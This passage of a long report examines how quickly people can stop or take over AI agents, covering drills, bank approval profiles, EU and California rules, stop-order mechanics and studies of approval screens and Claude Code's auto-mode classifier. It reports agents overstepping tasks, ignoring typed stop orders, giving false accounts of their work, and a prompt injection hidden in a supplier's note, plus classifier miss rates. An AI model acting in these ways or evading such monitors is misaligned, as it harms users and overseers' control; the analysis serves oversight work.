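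A stand-down drill should therefore measure the time until the system confirms the order and the time until its last action ends. A single successful drill is weak evidence that the stop function is reliable. As a rough rule, if the function works in all of n independent drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. After 30 successful drills, the failure rate could still be 10 per cent, and it takes about 150 to show that the function works at least 98 per cent of the time. That many is feasible for software, which can run the drill automatically every night, but a nightly drill with a single agent wouldn't reveal the problem in the military example.

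Companies can't run every drill on every agent. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ranks the need for live monitoring by how serious a failure would be, how easily someone could undo it and how much freedom the agent has. The same criteria make sense for choosing which drills to run first. The wholesaler, for example, should test payments to new accounts long before it tests meeting scheduling.

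### A proposed standard for banks

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these measurements. The paper is a working draft, circulated for comment in September 2026, and so far a proposal with no results from real banks. A profile states what a particular agent may do, where, how independently and under which controls, and gives the evidence for each claim.

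The draft grades an AI's independence from T0, where it can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval and must be able to put itself into a safe state. Human overrides matter most in the grades between. At T2, a person approves every important action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or encounters a defined hazard.

A bank can't claim T2 merely because its software requires a click. It has to show that the approvals involve real checking, using several kinds of evidence:

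- approval latency, the time reviewers take to approve a proposal
- the edit rate and the rejection rate, the shares of proposals they change or refuse
- whether the screen shows what the action will affect and what the consequences will be
- the quality of a sample of past reviews
- habituation testing, in which the bank occasionally inserts a wrong proposal, counts how often reviewers catch it, and blocks it before it can do harm

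Approval latency is better at identifying careless reviewers than careful ones. Someone who approves a 500-word request in three seconds can't have read it, but someone who takes four minutes may have been doing something else. The rejection rate also falls when the agent improves, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean reviewers have become careless. Habituation testing is the only listed measure that counts misses directly, so the others are best used to decide where to test more.

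If the logs show that reviewers approve by reflex, the draft reclassifies the agent as T3. That seems generous, because a T3 agent is supposed to recognise trouble and ask for help, and an agent built to wait for approval may have no way of doing so. With an inattentive reviewer, it would then have no working check and no way to ask for help. The draft's separate "unprofiled" status, for agents whose fallback nobody has specified, might describe such an agent better.

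For T3 the bank would measure the handover by recording whether the agent asked for help at the right moments, how long the person took to acknowledge the request, and how long it was until the person was in competent control. It would also record what information the person received and what the agent did while waiting. Timing competent control separately improves on the usual alert statistics, because acknowledgement was the part of a takeover that varied least in the driving experiments. But the draft doesn't define competent control for tasks such as a half-finished investigation into money laundering. Each bank would have to define it, and their times won't be comparable until they agree on a definition.

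A profile can be based on the bank's own documents, its own tests, or an outside assessor's tests. Even with an outside assessor, Hsu and colleagues consider the bank's approval logs indispensable, since nothing else shows how its reviewers behave in daily work. In the draft's two worked examples, a profile expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change significantly. A one-month limit makes sense for an agent that changes often, but a small team may not review enough planted errors in that time to produce a reliable catch rate.

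Hsu and colleagues say the thresholds still need testing in the field. They leave open which patterns in approval logs indicate careful review, and whether a reviewer's performance in habituation tests predicts how that person handles unusual real cases. They also want protections for employees, so that banks don't use the tests to punish them.

### When people work to the measure

Staff watch more closely than usual when they know a drill is coming, so an announced drill measures what they can do. It can be worth running unannounced drills as well, which come closer to measuring normal performance. If supervisors catch 95 per cent of planted errors when warned and 60 per cent when not, they have the skill and the problem is attention or workload. If they catch 60 per cent either way, more reminders to be vigilant will hardly help.

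Hunter and colleagues warn that unannounced drills may make employees anxious about being tricked at any moment, and that people who have failed a drill may start rejecting good advice. Some may switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. An organisation should also count false alarms, which would reveal this excessive caution.

Speed targets can do more damage than the drills. Rootly points out that engineers with a target for time to acknowledge will click on alerts quickly without necessarily dealing with them. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* reports a similar warning from Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that security analysts judged on how fast they close cases will dismiss alerts instead of investigating them.

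Comparing individuals by response time can even rank a better reviewer below a worse one. Expel's *How can SOC performance metrics be misleading?* describes an analyst who was considered one of the best on the team but had a much longer average response time than colleagues. The company found that this analyst had been identifying genuine incidents, which takes longer than dismissing alerts. The explanation is plausible, though Expel sells security services and gives no figures. Similarly, a payments supervisor who phones a supplier to check new bank details will look slower than a colleague who approves them without calling.

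Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* reports that the NCSC advises judging a security team only by whether it detects and responds to attacks in time, and testing this by staging attacks. Managers may still count cases to see how the week is going, but they shouldn't report the counts to their superiors, or arguably to the analysts. The wholesaler could likewise use approval times to notice an overloaded supervisor and planted errors to judge whether its overrides work.

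### Figures that organisations publish

No organisation appears to publish regular figures on how many faults, planted or real, its supervisors of AI agents stopped in time and how many they missed. GitLab's handbook defines similar measures, but they cover failures of an online service, and it gives targets rather than results. Hsu and colleagues report that Stripe, a payments company, says it merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes each week after human review. That figure shows the reviewers' workload, but not how many faulty changes they let through.

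Other figures come from surveys in which respondents rate their own ability without having to demonstrate it. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by WanAware, a company that sells monitoring software, in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could root out rogue agents, but only 26 per cent thought they could measure the effects of one within minutes.

The hour the UK's AI Security Institute took to contain its agents in July 2026 is a real measurement, but of a single event. Companies may have good reasons to keep drill results private, since an attacker could use a published miss rate to estimate how likely a bad payment is to get through. An outside assessor could check the figures without publishing them, but the public would then have to trust the assessor.

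## What laws and technical standards require

Most rules on human oversight require that a person can intervene, but they don't say how soon the intervention has to work or oblige companies to show how quickly their supervisors stop a faulty system. The rules that do set time limits come from fields where engineers have a fair idea of how fast harm develops, such as share trading and motorway driving.

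### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 14 applies to the systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help decide who receives public benefits. Developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
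- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure

The Act qualifies all five with the words "as appropriate and proportionate" and sets no time limit for any of them. If the wholesaler's pause function had frozen the queue at 11:05, five minutes after the money had gone, it would still have counted as a stop button. A court might decide that such a late stop isn't effective oversight, since under Article 14, oversight should also aim to prevent or minimise risks. But a developer can't tell from the text how fast the stop must be. These requirements probably wouldn't apply to the wholesaler anyway, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

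The duty concerning automation bias is the weakest of the five, because people evidently don't overcome a tendency just by being aware of it. More than a quarter of the Volvo drivers hit an obstacle even though they had learned that the car might not brake for one.

The Act better covers the conditions for effective oversight that the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted in its 2025 paper. Article 14 covers the means of intervening and much of the information overseers need. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A manager who forbade overrides, as some did in the Polish employment service, would have trouble justifying that under Article 26. A workload that leaves an adviser no time to use her authority is harder to challenge. Article 14 also doesn't require a system to hand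 unusual cases to a person, and the Supervisor warned against assuming that systems will do so.

Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The second confirmation adds less protection if both people compare the same blurred photographs.

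None of this applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, with human oversight as one of the topics. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference, a developer who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, which was one of the reasons for the postponement. At the end of that year the standard on oversight was still a draft, and the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the high-risk requirements.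 A standard could require each developer to state and test how long a stop takes, without setting one time for every system.

### Knight Capital and the trading rules

A slow stop can be expensive in share trading. In the summer of 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. That server still contained a function Knight no longer used, which the new type of order switched on when the market opened on 1 August. The function kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. In about 45 minutes Knight sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 from its customers. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

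The US Securities and Exchange Commission described Knight's response in a 2013 order. Before trading began, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the market was open, staff tried to find the cause while the servers kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, and the old function then started on those too. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders.

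The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied to algorithmic trading firms since January 2018, covers most of these failures. A firm must have a "kill functionality" to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. The trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time, and their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event.

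At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost less than a million dollars in those five seconds. Most of the loss came during the rest of the 45 minutes. The regulation sets no numerical limit on how long a firm may take to respond to an alert, but it requires a process for taking remedial action "as soon as possible". A firm whose alert appears in four seconds and whose trader responds after forty minutes has met the only limit expressed in seconds, although a regulator would surely object to the delay.

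Another provision, which relies less on the trader's speed, requires firms to limit how many times a strategy can execute. When the strategy reaches the limit, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. If the trader isn't paying attention, the firm loses some business, but the error doesn't continue. However, the firm chooses the limit and can set it too high to help.

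The regulation also requires firms to stress-test the kill function, the monitoring and other controls every year, including at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. This kind of test is meant to detect the kind of overload that left Waymo's cars waiting in San Francisco. But a year is a long time to leave a standby function untested, as the earlier calculation for a pause function showed.

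### Ten seconds for the driver

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for cars that keep their lane and distance on motorways while the driver does something else. Countries adopted it in 2020 for speeds up to 60 km/h and later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The car has to detect when it can't continue and issue a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over, while it keeps driving. If the driver hasn't responded within four seconds, the car must escalate the warning and add a vibration or another signal the driver can feel.

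If the driver doesn't respond to a demand to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before it begins a "minimal risk manoeuvre". In this manoeuvre, it switches on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself rather than leave this to the driver.

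When automated driving must end at a point known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the takeover demand early enough that it can stop before that point if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at the normal braking limit, so the demand must come at least about 520 metres ahead.

Ten seconds is fairly generous compared with the average of 8.65 seconds recommended in the ten simulator studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed. The earlier lognormal estimate for young drivers in medium traffic implies that only about 0.2 per cent would need more than ten seconds to make any input. But these drivers had been doing nothing else, and someone who has to put down a laptop will take longer.

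The regulation can tolerate drivers who respond late because the car can carry out a fallback manoeuvre and stop itself. Nuclear engineers likewise require an automatic system wherever operators would have too little time to act. The safety of the fallback depends on where the car stops, since a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard to traffic behind it. The amended regulation therefore allows the car to change lanes during the manoeuvre to get out of the traffic.

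The regulation also says that if the driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the car must check that they seem attentive before handing over control, for example from the direction of their gaze. This is better than only checking for hands on the wheel. But a gaze check can't establish that a driver has understood the situation, since nearly all the Volvo drivers were looking at the road just before the crash or near miss.

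### California's proposed emergency shutdown

Lawmakers have also tried to require a stop function for the most advanced AI models. In 2024 California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047. Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, has no such requirement. A California Assembly analysis described SB 53 as a light-touch approach that relied on transparency.

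Newsom returned to the idea after AI agents had broken into several organisations. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on changes to the law. One option was a "kill switch" for frontier models, whose efficacy an independent organisation would verify "on an ongoing basis". The order didn't itself require companies to install one, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* pointed out. It also sets no stopping time. Continuous outside verification would still demand more than Article 14 does, because a company would have to show somebody else that its switch works.

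The agency's November report recommends that developers have verified protocols for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that developers would work out with cloud providers how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent testers would regularly check these procedures, and also check that a model can't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

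The state would step in only if a company failed or refused to contain the danger. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an Anadolu news agency report, reports that officials would also need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger has passed. The company could challenge the order in court, but the order would remain in force in the meantime.

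"Immediate" here describes when the company becomes legally bound to act. Before that, officials have to learn of the danger, gather evidence and decide, and afterwards the company's engineers have to carry out the order. A state shutdown power would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which was over before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. It is better suited to a danger that everybody can see and a company that won't stop. But according to Al Bayan, the report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

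The agency also wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The current deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. If the new one does too, companies would have to report incidents sooner after discovery, but they could still take as long as before to discover them.

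These are only recommendations so far, and California has no such shutdown power. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly. There are no licensed independent verifiers yet either, since the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for them. Their independence is also a concern. A METR staff member told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters. The report suggests the state could assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own.

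### Whether the law should fix a time

The rules differ in which parts of an override they time.

| Rule | Alert or request | Person's response | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No time | No time | No time |
| EU trading regulation | Within 5 seconds | "As soon as possible" | "Immediately" |
| UN Regulation 157 | Early enough for a safe handover | At least 10 seconds allowed | Automatic if the driver doesn't respond |
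| California's 2026 order | No time | No time | No time |

Requirements stated as numbers are easier to inspect, and they make it clear to companies what they have to build. Anyone with a stopwatch can check whether an alert appears within five seconds, but experts could disagree about whether oversight is "effective".

But a numerical requirement that suits one system may not suit another. A chatbot's harmful answer can do its damage as soon as somebody reads it, so a rule that staff must be able to stop the service within a minute would do little for that reader. In a power grid, abruptly stopping the software that balances supply and demand could cause a blackout, and a gradual handover to human operators may be safer. A number can also stay in a standard after the evidence for it no longer holds, as with the three seconds allowed for a test pilot's reaction.

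Anthropic, which sells AI agents and so has an interest in the outcome, argues against rules that prescribe particular patterns of interaction, such as human approval of every action. It expects such rules to add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and the evidence on approval fatigue supports this. It wants regulators to focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. But its argument doesn't apply to time limits as such. A rule that a stop must take effect within a minute leaves the company free to use approvals, live monitoring or an automatic cut-off.

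A regulator could avoid setting one time limit for every company by requiring each to work out how long its people have to respond to its most serious hazards, then show in unannounced drills how often they intervene in time. If they can't do so reliably, the company would have to automate the stop or slow the system down. Sherry and Bashatah's proposed limit on the share of late responses works this way. But companies gain from claiming that they have a long time to intervene. The wholesaler could say it has until the end of the day to stop a wrong payment, because banks sometimes return money. Someone independent would have to check that claim against when the bank actually releases the queued payments.

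## Changes to the control plane, and what tests of them show

When drills show that people intervene too late, a company can train them, hire more of them or change the control plane. Some changes make a stop order take effect sooner. Others give people more time, spare them some decisions, or let the agent wait safely until somebody is free. Researchers have tested several ways of handling approvals, with mixed results. Many of the other changes are supported only by engineering arguments, which may be sound but don't measure the benefit.

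### The path of a stop order

When the wholesaler's supervisor pressed pause at 10:44, the queue took five minutes to freeze. A stop order like hers passes through several steps, and each can add delay.

Before pausing an agent, the control plane must check that the operator is allowed to give the order. This takes seconds if the operator is logged in, but much longer if only an administrator can pause the agent and that administrator is away. In May 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. It would make sense to let many people pause an agent and only a few restart it, since an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than failing to pause when needed. The system still has to check who they are, because an outsider who could pause payments could disrupt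 the business.

The control plane then halts new actions at a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and the bank, mailbox or other tools it uses. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes such a gateway for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The gateway can forward each request, ask the user about it or block it. A pause enforced there applies from the agent's next request, however the agent interprets the order to pause. But if the agent has written a script that contacts the bank without going through the gateway, the script keeps running.

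Revoking the agent's credentials, such as passwords, keys and access tokens, closes that route. Some services check whether a token is still valid with every request. Others check only the expiry time written into the token, so a revoked token works until then. The supervisor gave her order 16 minutes before the bank would release the money. If tokens last an hour and she gives the order at a random point in that hour, the current token has a 73 per cent chance (44 ÷ 60) of still working at the deadline. A ten-minute token would always expire in time if the control plane refused to renew it.

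The agent may also have passed some of its work to other agents. If a stop order passes down a chain of agents and each checks for orders once a minute, an agent three levels down can keep working for up to three minutes. A shared gateway can block all the agents at once, but only if it has recorded which ones belong to the same job. Without that record, someone has to trace the agents while they keep working.

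The wholesaler waited five minutes because the agent was in the middle of a batch. If a batch of fifty payments takes five minutes, batches of ten would cut the longest wait to one minute. None of these changes recalls actions the agent has already sent. Payments already in the bank's queue must be cancelled separately before eleven o'clock, and a sent email usually can't be cancelled.

The supervisor then has to confirm that everything has stopped. She shouldn't rely on the agent's word, since agents gave a false account in some of the file-damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder that captures an agent's tool calls and their effects without using the agent's description of them. For payments, the bank's own list is better still, because it shows what the bank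 received. If the bank refreshes that list every fifteen minutes, she may have to wait that long to be sure.

Anyone undoing the damage should wait until the agent has stopped, since a running agent may repeat it. Restoring a deleted file from a copy reverses the deletion exactly, but if the agent has paid a stranger, the wholesaler can only ask for its money back.

### Why a typed "stop" is weaker

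The Meta researcher whose agent kept deleting her email had typed her order to stop to the agent itself, so the order depended on the agent to receive it, interpret it and carry it out. Agents usually read new messages between actions, so one waiting for a long command to finish may not receive the order for minutes. It may then misinterpret the order or give more weight to its original task. Other agents and scripts it has started may never receive the order.

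An order to the gateway blocks the agent from acting, so it doesn't depend on how the agent interprets instructions. But it can leave work half finished, whereas an agent that cooperates with an order to stop can complete the current payment and list what remains. A company can use both by telling the agent to finish up and having the gateway block it thirty seconds later. If harm is growing quickly, the gateway should block the agent first.

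Cutting the agent off from its AI model also may not stop everything it is doing. The agent can't plan new steps without the model, but a program it has already started may go on deleting files. Disconnecting the network keeps that program from reaching other systems, but not from damaging the machine it runs on. A full stop therefore has to end running programs too.

### The NCSC's advice of August 2026

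The NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had done things nobody had approved. It said formal guidance would follow. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting both network access and communication with the model. They should also monitor higher-risk agents in real time and name the people responsible for them.

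Other parts of the advice are meant to make it easier to stop a single agent. Each agent should have its own identity and hold only the credentials its task requires, preferably short-lived ones. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, points out that someone who notices odd behaviour at two in the morning can then tell which agent is responsible and switch off only that agent. If five agents share an account, revoking its password stops all five, so a supervisor may hesitate to do it.

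The NCSC also recommends running every agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach. Heaton, a technology consultant, describes four levels of network access. The agent can reach the whole internet at the first level, only approved addresses at the second, only the service that runs its model at the third, and nothing outside the sandbox at the fourth, where the model runs inside the sandbox too. The higher the level, the fewer places a stop order has to reach. But the wholesaler's agent can't go beyond the second level because it has to contact the bank, where it can do the most harm.

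Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that organisations should make it easy for outsiders to see whose agent they are dealing with. This could have helped Hugging Face, which detected an intrusion but did not know that OpenAI's agents were behind it. Identifying the owner this way will help less if an agent attacks from a machine it has broken into, because nothing there ties its activity to its owner.

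The accounts of the NCSC's advice give no measured stopping times, and "immediately" is as vague there as in the laws. The NCSC says it based the advice on its own research, and each measure has a clear rationale, but an organisation would still have to run stand-down drills to find out how long its own stop takes.

Security agencies from several countries are more cautious about which tasks agents should do at all. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance that the NCSC co-wrote, says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In a passage that ASIS International quotes, it tells them to put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency. By that standard, the wholesaler should not yet have let an agent pay suppliers on its own.

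### Stopping an agent and taking over its work

Interrupting an agent and taking over its work require different things, so one screen may not suit both. A supervisor needs an interrupt control that she can find immediately and use even if she only suspects a problem. To take over from an agent that makes payments, she needs to know which payments have gone out, which are in progress and which remain, and she needs her own bank login.

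An interruption should be easy to reverse. The supervisor hesitated for three minutes because the queue also held an overdue rent payment. If she could have frozen the whole queue and then released the rent, she could have pressed pause before deciding. A button that froze only the suspicious payments would also have let the rent through, but she would have had to identify those payments first, which took her nine minutes.

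A handoff summary can shorten the takeover by listing what the agent has done and assumed. A line such as "matched this invoice to the supplier by name only" would show the operator where to look. The control plane should take the facts in the summary from its own records, because an agent that has confused two suppliers will probably repeat the mistake when it describes its work. The agent's explanation can appear separately, labeled as a claim to check.

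The pause control and the page of history should be on separate screens, because someone who has to press pause within a minute shouldn't have to read the history first, while someone about to re-enter forty payments needs it. The case for this design rests on engineering argument and on the driving experiments, which distinguish a first response from competent control. A company could test it by timing both tasks in drills, with and without the history page.

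Staffing also limits how quickly anyone can use either screen. A named person who works 40 hours a week covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours an agent can run. The company has to name someone for the other hours or stop the agent when nobody is on duty.

### Giving people more time

A rate limit caps how much an agent can do before somebody reacts. If the wholesaler's agent can queue only one payment every five minutes, it can queue at most ten in the 49 minutes before the supervisor's order takes effect, instead of all forty of that morning's payments. A limit on the total value would guard against one very large payment, which a limit on the number of payments would let through.

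A delayed commit holds an action for a fixed time before making it final, which widens the window for stopping it. The operator in the earlier lognormal example, with a median response of 60 seconds and a spread of 0.8, was late 8.5 per cent of the time with a 180-second window. A 360-second window would reduce that to 1.3 per cent. Halving her median response to 30 seconds would have the same effect, but would be much harder than adding three minutes to a timer.

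The gain may be smaller in practice, since people can take longer to respond when they have more time, as drivers did in the takeover experiments. Delay also doesn't help with faults that nobody notices. If one payment in a thousand is wrong, it holds up 999 correct payments for each wrong one. The wholesaler could delay fewer correct payments by holding only those to new or changed bank accounts.

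Making actions reversible gives people even more time to intervene, because they can still undo the harm after it happens. An agent can move files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them, or copy a database before changing it. The control plane has to keep these backups where the agent can't delete them, and someone has to notice the problem before the backups expire.

The case for rate limits, delays and reversible actions rests on engineering arguments supported by arithmetic. It is strongest for rate limits, because a low enough limit caps the harm even if nobody is watching, while a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to intervene.

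### Showing reviewers the consequences

The approval screen determines what a reviewer can notice. Hossain and colleagues give an example in which a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

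In their study, published in November 2026, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions on such requests. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. The simplest gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full log in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the action's consequence. For example, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

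| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it by consequence may have helped further, but after adjustment the last two screens differed by 7.9 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval, from a decrease of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8, includes zero. The consequence screen was also about five seconds faster than the log, though the interval for the time saved only just excludes zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen, so a one-sentence description of the consequence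 may be too short for those cases.

The better screens also made people refuse more legitimate requests, which matters when unsafe ones are rare. If ten requests in a thousand are unsafe, the rates in the table imply that a reviewer with the consequence screen would stop about three more of them than a reviewer with the short description, but would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests. Judging by the median times, a thousand decisions would take about nine hours instead of four and a half. A company that improves the screen without adding reviewers could develop a backlog, and tired reviewers might stop reading the extra information.

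Error rates in real use would differ, because people who expect half of the requests to be unsafe look harder than people who rarely see an unsafe one. The volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis. They also did not test what happens when the consequence statement is wrong. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken statement could produce the automation bias the screen is meant to counter, and they recommend testing for this with deliberate errors.

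They also tested the software behind the screen without people, as a gate that blocked any action it classified as forbidden or couldn't assess. Two small language models each worked through 120 tasks containing an attack. The gate cut the number of tasks in which they carried out an unsafe action from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks with the gate on. The gate reduced unsafe actions more than any screen did, although the tasks were scripted and the gate had a complete record of the models' actions. In a separate check, its detection rate for violations spread over several steps fell from 86 to 64 per cent when part of the record was missing.

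### Rules that users write in advance

A company could also reduce the number of decisions people must make by letting them set rules beforehand. In an experiment in August 2026, Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

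The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model let some actions through and asked the participant about the rest. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve each action | Model decides what to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
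| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The user-written rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than approving each action did (95 per cent interval, 8 to 32). The 14.5-point difference from the model-assisted group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

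Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they postponed most decisions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants explicitly approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under "allow".

The 66.8 per cent approval rate can't be compared fairly with the other groups' rates on its own, because people who chose "never" had removed actions they would probably have refused, leaving the more acceptable ones. But this can't account for the whole gap. Of all 245 overreaching actions in the group, including those that rules settled, 60.4 per cent went ahead, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that decided on each action individually.

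Participants who set rules may have felt protected and looked less closely at the remaining requests. They may also have come to see spending requests as acceptable in principle because they had chosen "ask" for them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the groups differed in several ways at once. Assignment also wasn't fully random, since Yan put all the later recruits into the rules group.

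Overreaching actions aren't always harmful, and many users would welcome a call to the airport about the flight. All 31 people in the rules group who saw a request to make that call approved it, as did 30 of 34 in the first group. The gap between the groups remains when that request is left out, with people approving 61 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw under rules and 32 per cent when they judged every action. Nobody was spending their own money, so real users might have been stricter about all of these actions.

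In the second group, participants approved nearly half of the seven overreaching actions, even though the model had flagged all of them. Selecting the right requests for a person to review is therefore not enough, because the person also needs a reason to refuse.

Decisive rules also depend on software that recognises which actions they cover. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools into categories from their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interventions to 7 per cent. Yan concludes that the sorting isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

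### Auto mode, where a model approves

Anthropic went further and let a model replace most human approvals in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users had been accepting 93 per cent of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 per cent by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and for those users any automatic check is an improvement.

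In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those in its project without a check, partly because the user can review and reverse the edits using stored earlier versions. A second model, the classifier, checks most other actions before they run. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about the actions it flagged. The classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action, or the content the agent has read, such as web pages, which could contain hidden instructions.

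When the agent hands work to another agent, the classifier also checks the assignment, because the second agent would otherwise treat the first agent's instruction as the user's. It checks again when the second agent returns its work, but at that point it can only add a warning.

In Anthropic's tests, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its task, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. It also missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial data leaks. The quick check alone missed only 6.6 per cent of the dangerous actions and 1.8 per cent of the leaks, but it wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. Anthropic thus accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions.

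In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. People can make the same mistake when judging an agent's actions, but a user who is asked directly at least knows what she meant.

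Anthropic then used a seeded fault to compare the classifier with people. In each session of a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

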